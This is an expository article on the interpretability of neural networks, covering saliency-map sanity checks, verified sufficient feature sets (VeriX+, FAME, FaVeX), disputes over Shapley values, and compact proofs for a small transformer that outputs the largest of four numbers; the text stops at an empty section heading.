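# Trade-offs among faithfulness, precision and usefulness in explanations of neural network behaviour

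## What makes an explanation faithful, precise and useful

An explanation of a neural network is an account of how the network turns its inputs into its outputs. People need explanations because nobody writes a network's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the engineers who run it usually do not know what method the finished network uses. The field of interpretability offers many kinds of explanation, including heat maps over images, short programs, diagrams of internal parts, mathematical proofs and plain English sentences. These differ in how closely they match what the network computes (faithfulness), how exactly they state what it will do (precision) and how much they help the people who oversee it (usefulness). An explanation that does well on one of these often does badly on another.

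### Weights, activations and attention heads

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. When the network receives an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, it multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The results are called activations, and they vary with the input. Each round of these calculations is a layer. One layer's activations feed the next, and the last layer gives the output, for example one score for every category the photograph might belong to.

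Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to those numbers. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats this running total as a channel that all the layers read from and write to. Attention heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which Zhao likens to a request, an address and the content stored at that address. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the match scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's list. Heads in successive layers can together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and fetch the token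 that came after it.

A researcher with access to a neural network can read every weight, compute every activation and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this researcher to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Such a physicist would still not have a theory of the weather, and knowing every weight likewise does not give the researcher a theory of the network's behaviour.

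Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the refusal of one loan application, while a global explanation covers the network's behaviour over all inputs or a whole class of them. Local explanations are easier to produce, but a hundred correct ones do not amount to a global one, because the next input may activate a part of the network that none of the earlier inputs did.

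### Saliency maps

The most familiar local explanation is the saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to one output. The simplest version uses the gradient. For each pixel, a program calculates how much the score for the chosen category would change if the pixel's value changed by a tiny amount, and colours the pixel to show the result. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the gradient map is (3, −0.5) whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, because these are the model's weights. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, and it describes the network's behaviour only for inputs very close to the image being explained.

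Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered specks, so researchers devised alternatives. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has already condensed the image, and produces soft blobs. Guided BackProp discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Integrated Gradients sums the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Several of these methods produce attractive pictures that clearly show the outline of an animal in the photograph.

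*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map's visual appeal is little evidence of its faithfulness. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output end, which erased what the classifier had learned. The maps from Guided BackProp, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, hardly changed, while plain gradient and GradCAM maps did. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The shape of the bird in the test picture remained visible through several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost immediately. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorise them. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced images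 much like some of the maps.

Later work qualified these results, but not the warning against judging a map by eye. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided BackProp passes a modified test in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

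More recently, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the specks in a raw gradient map are a real property of the network, because ReLU networks change their outputs abruptly and sometimes depend on individual pixels. A method that smooths the map in effect explains a smoother surrogate for the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradients and the surrogate's, summed over the data. Because the surrogate usually exists only implicitly, they estimate the gap from how much fine detail a method adds or removes. The table gives their figures for a small ReLU network, in the paper's scaled units, beside the older test results.

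| Method | Fine detail in the map | Explanation gap | Randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | map changes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | map changes (shuffled labels) |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | map changes |
| Guided BackProp | 0.300 | 0.090 | map hardly changes (random weights) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | outline stays, signs change |

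The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the gap measures a map's distance from the plain gradient, and using it assumes that this gradient is the right thing to explain. GradCAM passes the 2018 tests but has one of the largest gaps. The tests check whether a map depends on the learned weights at all, while the gap measures how much detail the map has lost. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a network with a softened ReLU. Its plain gradient maps had a detail score of 0.202, smoother than any in the table, but their gap was zero because the network itself was smoother.

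*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of input features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. Suppose two models predict house prices equally well, one relying mainly on floor area and the other on the number of rooms. A faithful ranking must put floor area first for one model and the number of rooms first for the other, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A complete ranking cannot leave the two features tied.

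### Three definitions, and a word to keep apart from them

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds, and an explanation can be convincing without being faithful at all. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a text generator trained on human-written explanations that produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These explanations will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the reasons for the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and they regard this as possibly the worst case of all.

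Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too, so that the activations it implies at each layer are close to the real ones. For example, one calculator might look up 7 × 8 in a table while another adds 7 eight times. The explanation "it adds repeatedly" predicts the answers of both but describes how only the second one works. The stronger sense matters most for predicting behaviour outside the range already tested, where two methods that have agreed so far may give different answers. Both senses are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the network to fail somewhere, and they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, instead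 of rejecting it as unfaithful because of a single counterexample.

Precision is how exactly an explanation states what the network will do, on which inputs and with what error. "The label stays 'cat' for every image that differs from this one by less than 2 percent in each pixel" is more precise than "The classifier responds to fur", even if the first statement is false. Philosophers of science measure a related idea by the expected logarithm of the probability that an explanation assigns to the data, calculated as if the explanation were correct. For a classifier of handwritten digits, an explanation that assigns probability 1 to a single digit scores log 1 = 0, the maximum, while one that assigns equal probability to all ten digits scores log 0.1, about −2.3.

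Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. The person is an overseer, someone responsible for checking the network, such as a developer, auditor, operator or regulator. Overseers have four main tasks:

- Predicting: saying what the network will do on an input nobody has tried.
- Checking: deciding whether to accept a particular output, or a claim about the network.
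- Finding faults: discovering, for instance, that a medical classifier has been reading the hospital's stamp on the scan.
- Correcting: changing the network so that the fault goes away and the rest still works.

An explanation can help with one task and not another. A heat map that highlights a hospital's stamp in an image may reveal that the model relies on the stamp without showing which weights to change. Experiments with readers measure usefulness directly, but they don't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with invented heat maps over text, which highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers trust the maps that look sensible, distrust the others and make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflects how the model reached its answer.

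The task also determines which baseline an explanation should be compared with. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose scores add up to the model's output and which, for a sum of two models, return the sum of their scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, are two such methods. For tasks such as spotting a feature the model should not be using, these methods can provably do no better than random guessing. Once the task is clear, running the model many times on altered inputs can work better than many more complex attribution methods.

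### How to test faithfulness

A proof uses the network's weights to show that an explanation holds for every input in a stated range. For example, it can show that a set of input features is sufficient, meaning that those features guarantee the prediction. An intervention test changes part of the network and checks whether the effect matches what the explanation implies. Interchange interventions, for example, replace an activation with one from another input. A prediction test applies the explanation to new inputs and counts how often it gives the network's output.

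The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes part of the computation or replaces it with something uninformative, such as zero or an average value. If an explanation credits one attention head with carrying a person's name to the end of a sentence, ablating that head should make the name disappear from the output. Zhao cautions that success shows only that the part was necessary on the inputs tested, and that another part may take over its role on different inputs. Zhao also warns that ablation can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it usually works.

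Ablation also works on inputs. An experimenter can blank out the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, defines a faithful map as one that marks every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. Testing this requires two measurements, one for important features the map misses and one for unimportant features it flags. The study warns that results depend on the size of the patches, on what replaces them, and on whether the confidence score refers to the predicted category or the correct one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for language models, where different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. It describes validating faithfulness as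 an open problem.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who could recognise the right explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

### The full list of weights against the one-line rule

A complete list of a network's weights, with instructions for running the network, is perfectly faithful and precise, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a similar case, a record of every calculation the network performs on one input. This record amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it compresses nothing and gives no insight into how the network will handle other inputs.

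Suppose a bank's network approves nearly all applicants above a certain income and refuses nearly all below it, so a one-line rule about income predicts its decision 95 percent of the time. Anyone can read and use the rule, but over a million applications it mispredicts the network's decision for 50,000 applicants and doesn't show which ones. Those applicants may be scattered at random, or they may be nearly everyone who applied from one district, which an auditor would want to know.

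Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured this kind of loss. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula captured 92 percent of the variation in those predictions. But against the true costs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.87, a linear formula fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, and the formula that imitated the network scored only 0.67. The 8 percent that the imitation missed contained what made the network more accurate than a plain linear formula. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, he trained on the middle 80 percent of the income range. The imitation captured about 65 percent of the network's variation in that range but 29 percent among homes in the lowest-income tenth, a drop that the average over familiar inputs did not reveal.

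More detail would fix the rule but make it longer. Zhao describes the same tension among faithfulness, legibility and coverage: a small circuit labelled by hand may be easy to read but incomplete, while a huge graph extracted by a program may be faithful but impossible for anyone to read.

### The explanatory-virtues framework

If no explanation can be fully faithful, precise and useful at once, researchers need a way to choose between competing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model, though both had seemed valid. To help researchers choose, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

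An explanation must first meet four conditions. It must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could turn out false. The framework then judges it by virtues drawn from four traditions. The Bayesian virtues are accuracy on the data, precision as defined by the formula above, and fit with background knowledge. Thomas Kuhn's are consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data not used to form the explanation. The physicist David Deutsch contributes the requirement that an explanation be hard to vary. The framework scores an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and counts it as hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. The fourth tradition adds a requirement for general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to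 vary as the most important virtues, and by that ranking the full record of calculations is a poor explanation despite its perfect accuracy.

They then grade four families of methods. Clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and represents each group by a typical member, is simple but does not trace causes. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features, risk giving explanations that are too easy to vary, because some of the features barely affect the network's output. Circuits, subsets of the network's parts that carry out one behaviour, score well for tracing causes and being testable, but researchers usually study each circuit alone and derive no general laws from them. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, score best. This method favours explanations that give a tight guarantee from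 a short proof, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

The grades are the two researchers' own judgements against a rubric, and they concede that the field has no settled measure of simplicity. Their candidate measures are the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. None of these depends on the reader, and a very short program can be very hard to follow. The framework treats usefulness mainly as one form of fruitfulness, and its examples are researchers' own tasks, such as making a model forget something. Preferring simple explanations of a network also requires some reason to expect them to be true. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that when networks generalise beyond their training data, the methods they have learned are ones that people can understand.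 If some behaviour is an exception, a preference for simple explanations will favour a wrong one.

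## Image classifiers: pixels that guarantee a prediction

A sufficient feature set is a local explanation backed by a proof. For an image classifier, it is a group of pixels that guarantees the label will stay the same as long as those pixels keep their values, however the other pixels vary within a stated range. Saliency maps rank pixels without any such guarantee. Writers on logic also call a sufficient feature set an "abductive explanation" or a "sufficient reason".

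### Minimal and minimum sets

Suppose a network takes an input x and predicts class k. For a chosen range ε, a set S of features is sufficient if the network predicts k for every input x′ that agrees with x on S and satisfies |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i outside S. The features outside S are free, and ε is the most that each may move from its value in x. Some definitions let free features take any value. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prefer a bounded range because unlimited freedom can produce explanations too coarse to be useful.

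The set of all n features is always sufficient, so small sets are more interesting. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. It is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features.

Suppose a classifier has three features a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when 2a + b + c exceeds 1.5. The input is a = b = c = 1. Keeping a at 1 guarantees a total of at least 2, so {a} is sufficient. Keeping both b and c at 1 guarantees the same, so {b, c} is sufficient too. Neither b nor c is enough alone, since the total could then fall to 1. Both {a} and {b, c} are minimal, but only {a} is minimum. Wu and colleagues look for minimal sets rather than minimum ones, because the number of minimal sets to search for a minimum one can grow exponentially with the number of features.

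### Freeing one pixel at a time

The standard method, deletion, starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each one in turn. At each step, a verifier, a program that reasons about all the inputs in a range at once, checks whether the feature can vary, together with those already free, without changing the prediction. The method frees the feature if the verifier proves that it can, and keeps it fixed if the verifier finds a counterexample, meaning an input in the range that the network labels differently. One pass through the features leaves a minimal set of fixed features.

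The set that deletion finds depends on the order in which it tries the inputs. In the example, if it starts with a, it can free a because b and c alone bring the total to 2. It can then free neither b nor c, so it ends with {b, c}. If it starts with b, it frees b, then c, and ends with {a}. VeriX+, the program of Wu and colleagues, therefore ranks the pixels first. For each pixel, it calculates how low the score of the predicted class could fall if only that pixel varied, and it starts with the pixels that could lower the score least. On a network that classifies traffic signs, this ranking cut the average set from 569 pixels to 356.

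Checking every feature separately in parallel and freeing all those that pass would be faster, but it is unsound. In the example, a and b each pass alone, but with both free, the input a = b = 0, c = 1 gives a total of 1 and the answer no. VeriX+ saves time soundly by checking a whole batch of pixels varying together, and halving the batch when the proof fails. Fixing features in parallel is safe, however, because if freeing a feature produces a counterexample, that counterexample will still exist when more features are free.

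The verifier takes up most of the computing time. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to 2²⁰ combinations of states, about a million, and each further ReLU doubles the number. Verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Deletion may need one such check for every pixel. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier programs could compute truly minimal sets only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs.

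### FAME: freeing pixels in batches

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, replace most of the exact checks with a cheaper calculation that can free many pixels together.

The calculation begins with linear bounds. For each class i other than the predicted one, a program computes an upper bound on the score of class i minus the score of the predicted class. This difference is negative for the original image, and the label can change only if it reaches zero for some i. The program works through the network, enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, and produces a linear function of the pixels that is at least as large as the difference everywhere in the range. If this function stays below zero throughout the range, the network cannot predict class i for any image in it.

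In a linear function the effects of the pixels simply add up. Write bᵢ for the bound's value at the original image and cᵢⱼ for the most that pixel j can add to it, which is the size of the pixel's coefficient times ε. The batch certificate for a set A of pixels is

Φ(A) = maxᵢ (bᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ), with the sum over the pixels j in A.

If Φ(A) is zero or less, every pixel in A can go free at once, because the sum already includes their worst joint effect.

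FAME then has to choose a large set A of pixels to free. This is a knapsack problem in which each wrong class sets a budget of −bᵢ and each freed pixel uses up part of every budget. An exact solution is slow when there are many classes, so FAME works greedily, each time freeing the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20 and three pixels that use 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3. The pixels' largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the greedy method frees the third pixel and then the first, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. The second pixel stays fixed because freeing it would bring the first total to 12, over the budget of 10. In a single round on four test networks, the greedy method left on average fewer than nine extra features fixed compared with an exact solver, and took about a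 tenth of the time.

FAME's last component, refinement, addresses the looseness of linear bounds when every pixel may vary, since loose bounds free few pixels. FAME assumes that at most m pixels vary at once, which tightens the bounds, and frees a batch of no more than m. It tries different values of m, keeps the largest batch, recalculates the bounds with those pixels free, and repeats until it can free no further batch. It then tests the remaining pixels one by one with the same kind of bound. The pixels left fixed are sufficient to guarantee the prediction, but the set is minimal only relative to the bounds, since a pixel may remain fixed because the bounds were too loose to free it. To reach true minimality, an optional final phase searches for counterexamples, fixes the pixels they show to be necessary, and runs VeriX+ with its exact verifier on the rest.

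Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and on German traffic signs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the brightness of free pixels could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. The table gives the average number of features in the set and the time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then exact refinement |
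|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME is clearly faster than VeriX+ when it uses only bounds. On the convolutional sign network, it reached 322 features in 7 seconds, while VeriX+ reached 338 in 185 seconds. Without the exact phase, however, there is no proof that the 322 are minimal. With the exact phase, FAME took as long as VeriX+ on the fully connected digit network.

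FAME's advantage in size is less certain. On the fully connected sign network, its sets were larger than those of VeriX+, and a single round without refinement had left only 243 features. On the two digit networks, FAME's sets of 224 and 114 pixels were smaller than those from the rerun of VeriX+, but larger than the roughly 180 and 101 pixels that Wu and colleagues had reported for VeriX+ at the same range.

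Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a deeper residual network that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. One greedy round freed fewer than 6 pixels. Repeated refinement freed about 476 in 32 minutes, but they report an average of only 241 for the complete procedure, which leaves more than three quarters of the pixels fixed.

### Other routes to larger networks

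Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead of loosening the check. They merge neurons that behave alike over the range and track the error, so the smaller network gives each class an interval guaranteed to contain its original score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the set is sufficient for the original network too. If the check fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there as well, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the merging was too crude, so the program splits some neurons and tries again.

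When run to completion, the procedure gives the same minimal set as ordinary deletion, and it took 41 percent less time on digits and 56 percent less on traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its sets averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

De Palma and colleagues start from what happens when a verifier runs out of time. In one of their examples, a small network classifies tumours from nine measurements. The verifier proves that the first five can vary without changing the classification, finds a counterexample for the sixth, times out on the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary, and times out on the ninth. Ordinary deletion reports the sixth, seventh and ninth as the explanation, although it includes the seventh and ninth only because the verifier timed out. Their program, FaVeX, marks the seventh as unknown and lets it vary in the later checks.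 The verifier then finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth. FaVeX therefore reports the sixth, eighth and ninth as having counterexamples and the seventh as unresolved.

De Palma and colleagues ran FaVeX under both definitions on a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, at a range of 0.25. Under the standard definition, which counts every timeout as part of the explanation, it spent four hours per image, fixed 452 pixels and found no counterexamples. Under the new definition it took 74 minutes and gave 457 pixels, 207 with counterexamples and 249 unknown. These are averages over three images, and the network had been trained to be easier to verify. A counterexample here proves less than it would in a minimal set, because the unknown pixels were varying too. In the tumour example, for instance, varying the eighth measurement was harmless as long as the seventh stayed fixed.

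FaVeX also reuses work between successive checks, which usually differ by one pixel. It starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search, and varies only the new pixel. On small networks, this and other optimizations made it up to 16 times faster than VeriX+'s batch search.

### What the guarantee covers

Boumazouza and colleagues write that for formal explanations "fidelity is a hard constraint guaranteed by the verifier", so size is the only basis for comparing them. The guarantee has value, as results from Anchors show. This popular method looks for sufficient sets by sampling instead of proof. *VeriX* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of VeriX+, tested explanations from Anchors on 1,000 altered copies of each image, and only 37 out of 100 held for digits and 15 out of 100 for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues found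 that at most a quarter of the sets from Anchors and a similar method were sufficient.

But the guarantee holds only inside the stated range. In the digit experiments, a free pixel with brightness 0.50 may move between 0.45 and 0.55, so the guarantee doesn't cover turning it black. This limitation is clearest when the sufficient set is empty, which happens when no change within the range can alter the label. Every pixel is then free, and the formally correct explanation is that the prediction needs none of them, even though the label still depends on the ink. An empty set shows that the network is robust near this image, but not why it classified the image as a 7. Wu and colleagues found empty sets for 4 percent of the digits a network classified correctly, and for 52 percent after they had trained it to resist small changes. Both VeriX+ and FAME leave such images out of their averages.

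The guarantee also concerns only inputs and outputs. Two networks that give the same labels throughout the range have the same sufficient sets, even if they work differently inside. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, a sufficient set is behaviourally faithful in the range but not explanatorily faithful.

One prediction can also have many correct explanations. When De Palma and colleagues changed only the order in which they tried the pixels of a traffic sign, the average explanation for one small network shrank from 737 pixels to 352. Suppose that in the three-feature example a is the applicant's district, b is income and c is savings. A bank that tries to free the district first will obtain {income, savings}. This explanation is proved and minimal, but it leaves out the district, which alone would have guaranteed the same decision. To rule out a role for the district, an auditor needs to know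 that it belongs to no minimal set.

### Size and the probabilistic alternative

A person can hold a rule with three conditions in mind, but not a set of 224 pixels, which covers 29 percent of a digit image. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, consider size the most visible drawback of exact sets. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether such explanations are useful to people, and only trials with readers can show whether smaller sets help.

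They did find a use for these sets that doesn't require anyone to look at the pixels. On their fully connected digit network, the average set had 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong, so a large set suggests the prediction may be wrong. They also fed photographs and traffic signs to a digit classifier. Set size separated these images from real digits better than the network's own confidence did, with scores of 93 and 98 percent, where guessing would score 50.

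Izza and colleagues propose accepting less certainty to get shorter explanations. They accept a set of features if fixing those features and drawing the rest at random gives the same prediction with a probability above a chosen threshold δ. In the three-feature example, fixing b alone gives yes in three of the four combinations of a and c, so {b} is an acceptable explanation at a threshold of 0.7, though it does not guarantee the prediction.

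The probabilistic guarantee has drawbacks beyond the missing quarter. The probability depends on how one draws the free features, and real pixels are far from independent. Adding a feature can also lower the probability, whereas it never breaks the guarantee of an exact set, and this makes a smallest set harder to find. For classifiers in the form of logical circuits, the problem is believed to be even harder than NP-complete problems, because it involves counting solutions as well as finding them. Izza and colleagues obtained short sets efficiently for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some related models, but they did not test neural networks.

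### What would change the prediction

Another way to get a shorter answer is to ask what could overturn the decision. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all the others stay fixed. In the three-feature example, these sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Each shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set, because otherwise changing it would leave a sufficient set intact and the prediction would stay the same. The relation holds in both directions, so a program that lists all the sets of one kind can derive the other. This would give the auditor in the bank example what she needs.

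A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to a set of features would change the prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) strengthens this by specifying which values to change and which to keep to guarantee the new prediction. Its example is a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or when x₃ is 1, so the input (1, 0, 0) gives 0. One formal counterfactual is to set x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, which makes the output 1 whatever x₃ is. To compute it, the paper's program finds a contrastive set together with one changed input, then finds a sufficient set for that new input. The features in the sufficient set that did not change are the ones to keep fixed.

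The tests used small neural networks with 16 and 8 hidden neurons, trained on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 columns. Across 3,755 predictions, the median recipe changed one feature, but its guarantee also required keeping a median of 17 other features fixed, about as many as an ordinary sufficient set contains. Each computation took 0.3 seconds on average.

### The dispute over Shapley values

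Sufficient sets can also be used to judge other explanations. On this view, a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is irrelevant to the prediction. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who both worked on the probabilistic sets, have used this standard to criticise Shapley values, the scores that the SHAP method estimates. To calculate these scores, one fixes the features one at a time at their actual values, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant feature can receive a nonzero score and a relevant feature a score of zero.

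Two features are enough to show the problem. Suppose the output is 1 whenever p = 1. When p = 0, the output is 0 if q = 1 and 4 if q = 0. The input is p = q = 1, so the output is 1. Fixing p guarantees this output and fixing q does not, so {p} is the only minimal set and q is irrelevant. The expected output is 1.5 with both features random, 1 with only p fixed, 0.5 with only q fixed, and 1 with both fixed. If p is fixed first, p contributes −0.5 and q contributes 0. If q is fixed first, q contributes −1 and p contributes +0.5. The averages are 0 for p and −0.5 for q, so q receives the entire score even though it is irrelevant.

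One defence is that this example treats class labels as amounts. If 0, 1 and 4 are only names, it makes sense to explain the probability of the predicted class instead, which gives p a score of 0.5 and q a score of 0, as the critics want. This change does not resolve every case. In the classifier of Ignatiev and colleagues, where the classes are just 0 and 1, the only minimal sufficient set for the input (1, 0, 0) is {x₂, x₃}, yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 1/12.

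The better defence is that 1/12 is the correct answer to a different question. If nothing is known about x₂ and x₃, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the chance of output 1 from 5/8 to 3/4. Shapley values average such effects over every state of partial knowledge and, unlike counts of sufficient sets, add up exactly to the gap between this output and the average output. Membership in a minimal sufficient set is one meaning of relevance, and users need not adopt it. But an auditor who wants to know whether a decision could have rested on the applicant's district is asking the critics' question, and cannot answer it from a Shapley value of zero.

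## A small transformer whose accuracy is proved from its mechanism

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network's internals to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, whereas a sufficient feature set guarantees one prediction near one image without explaining the internals. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the method on a task small enough to check exhaustively, in which a transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They reasoned that understanding a network should make it possible to prove something about it with less computation than running it on every input. If so, an explanation can be judged by how much computation it saves and how high an accuracy it still guarantees.

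### How the network finds the largest number

Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the total. On average, the networks answered 99.92 percent of all possible sequences correctly.

Each transformer has a single layer with one attention head and no ReLUs. At the last position in the sequence, it produces a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score. Each of the four numbers adds to these scores in proportion to the attention the head gives it, and the last number also adds to them by a path that bypasses the head. Because there is only one layer, a researcher can multiply out the weight matrices and write these calculations as three 64-by-64 tables, plus two small tables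 for the effects of position.

The attention table holds the match score between every possible last number and every number the head might look at. In all 151 networks it consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, with a singular value (a measure of its strength) of about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next strongest. In the main pattern, the match score barely depends on the last number and rises by an average of 1.236 each time the number looked at increases by one. Attention depends on the exponential of the match score, so each number receives about e^1.236, or 3.4, times as much attention as the number just below it. In the sequence 12, 40, 5, 38, the 40 receives about 12 times as much attention as the 38, or 92 percent of the total, and the other two receive almost none.

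The second table shows that the head copies the numbers it attends to. Each number raises its own score most, and the other 63 scores are on average about 22 lower. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers matter little. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the match scores to zero, average accuracy rose only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

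### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

A compact proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number b. The researchers write the argument once, and it proves that b never exceeds the true accuracy of any network of this design. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The researchers use the explanation to design the program, but the argument does not depend on the explanation being true, so a wrong explanation leads to a low b that is still a valid lower bound.

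Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the written argument is short by comparison. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound b by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 gives the shortest possible proof and a vacuous bound. A brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and finds the exact accuracy, but needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

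A program between these extremes must give results that hold for sequences it never runs. It uses worst-case ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, to replace the values of the unexplained part with whichever ones would do the most harm. Ordinary ablation uses neutral values instead, and causal scrubbing uses values from other inputs. If the right answer still has the highest score under worst-case ablation, it will also have the highest score with the part's real values.

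The guarantee applies to exact real numbers, but computers round, and Gross and colleagues leave the rounding error to later work.

### The cubic and sub-cubic proofs

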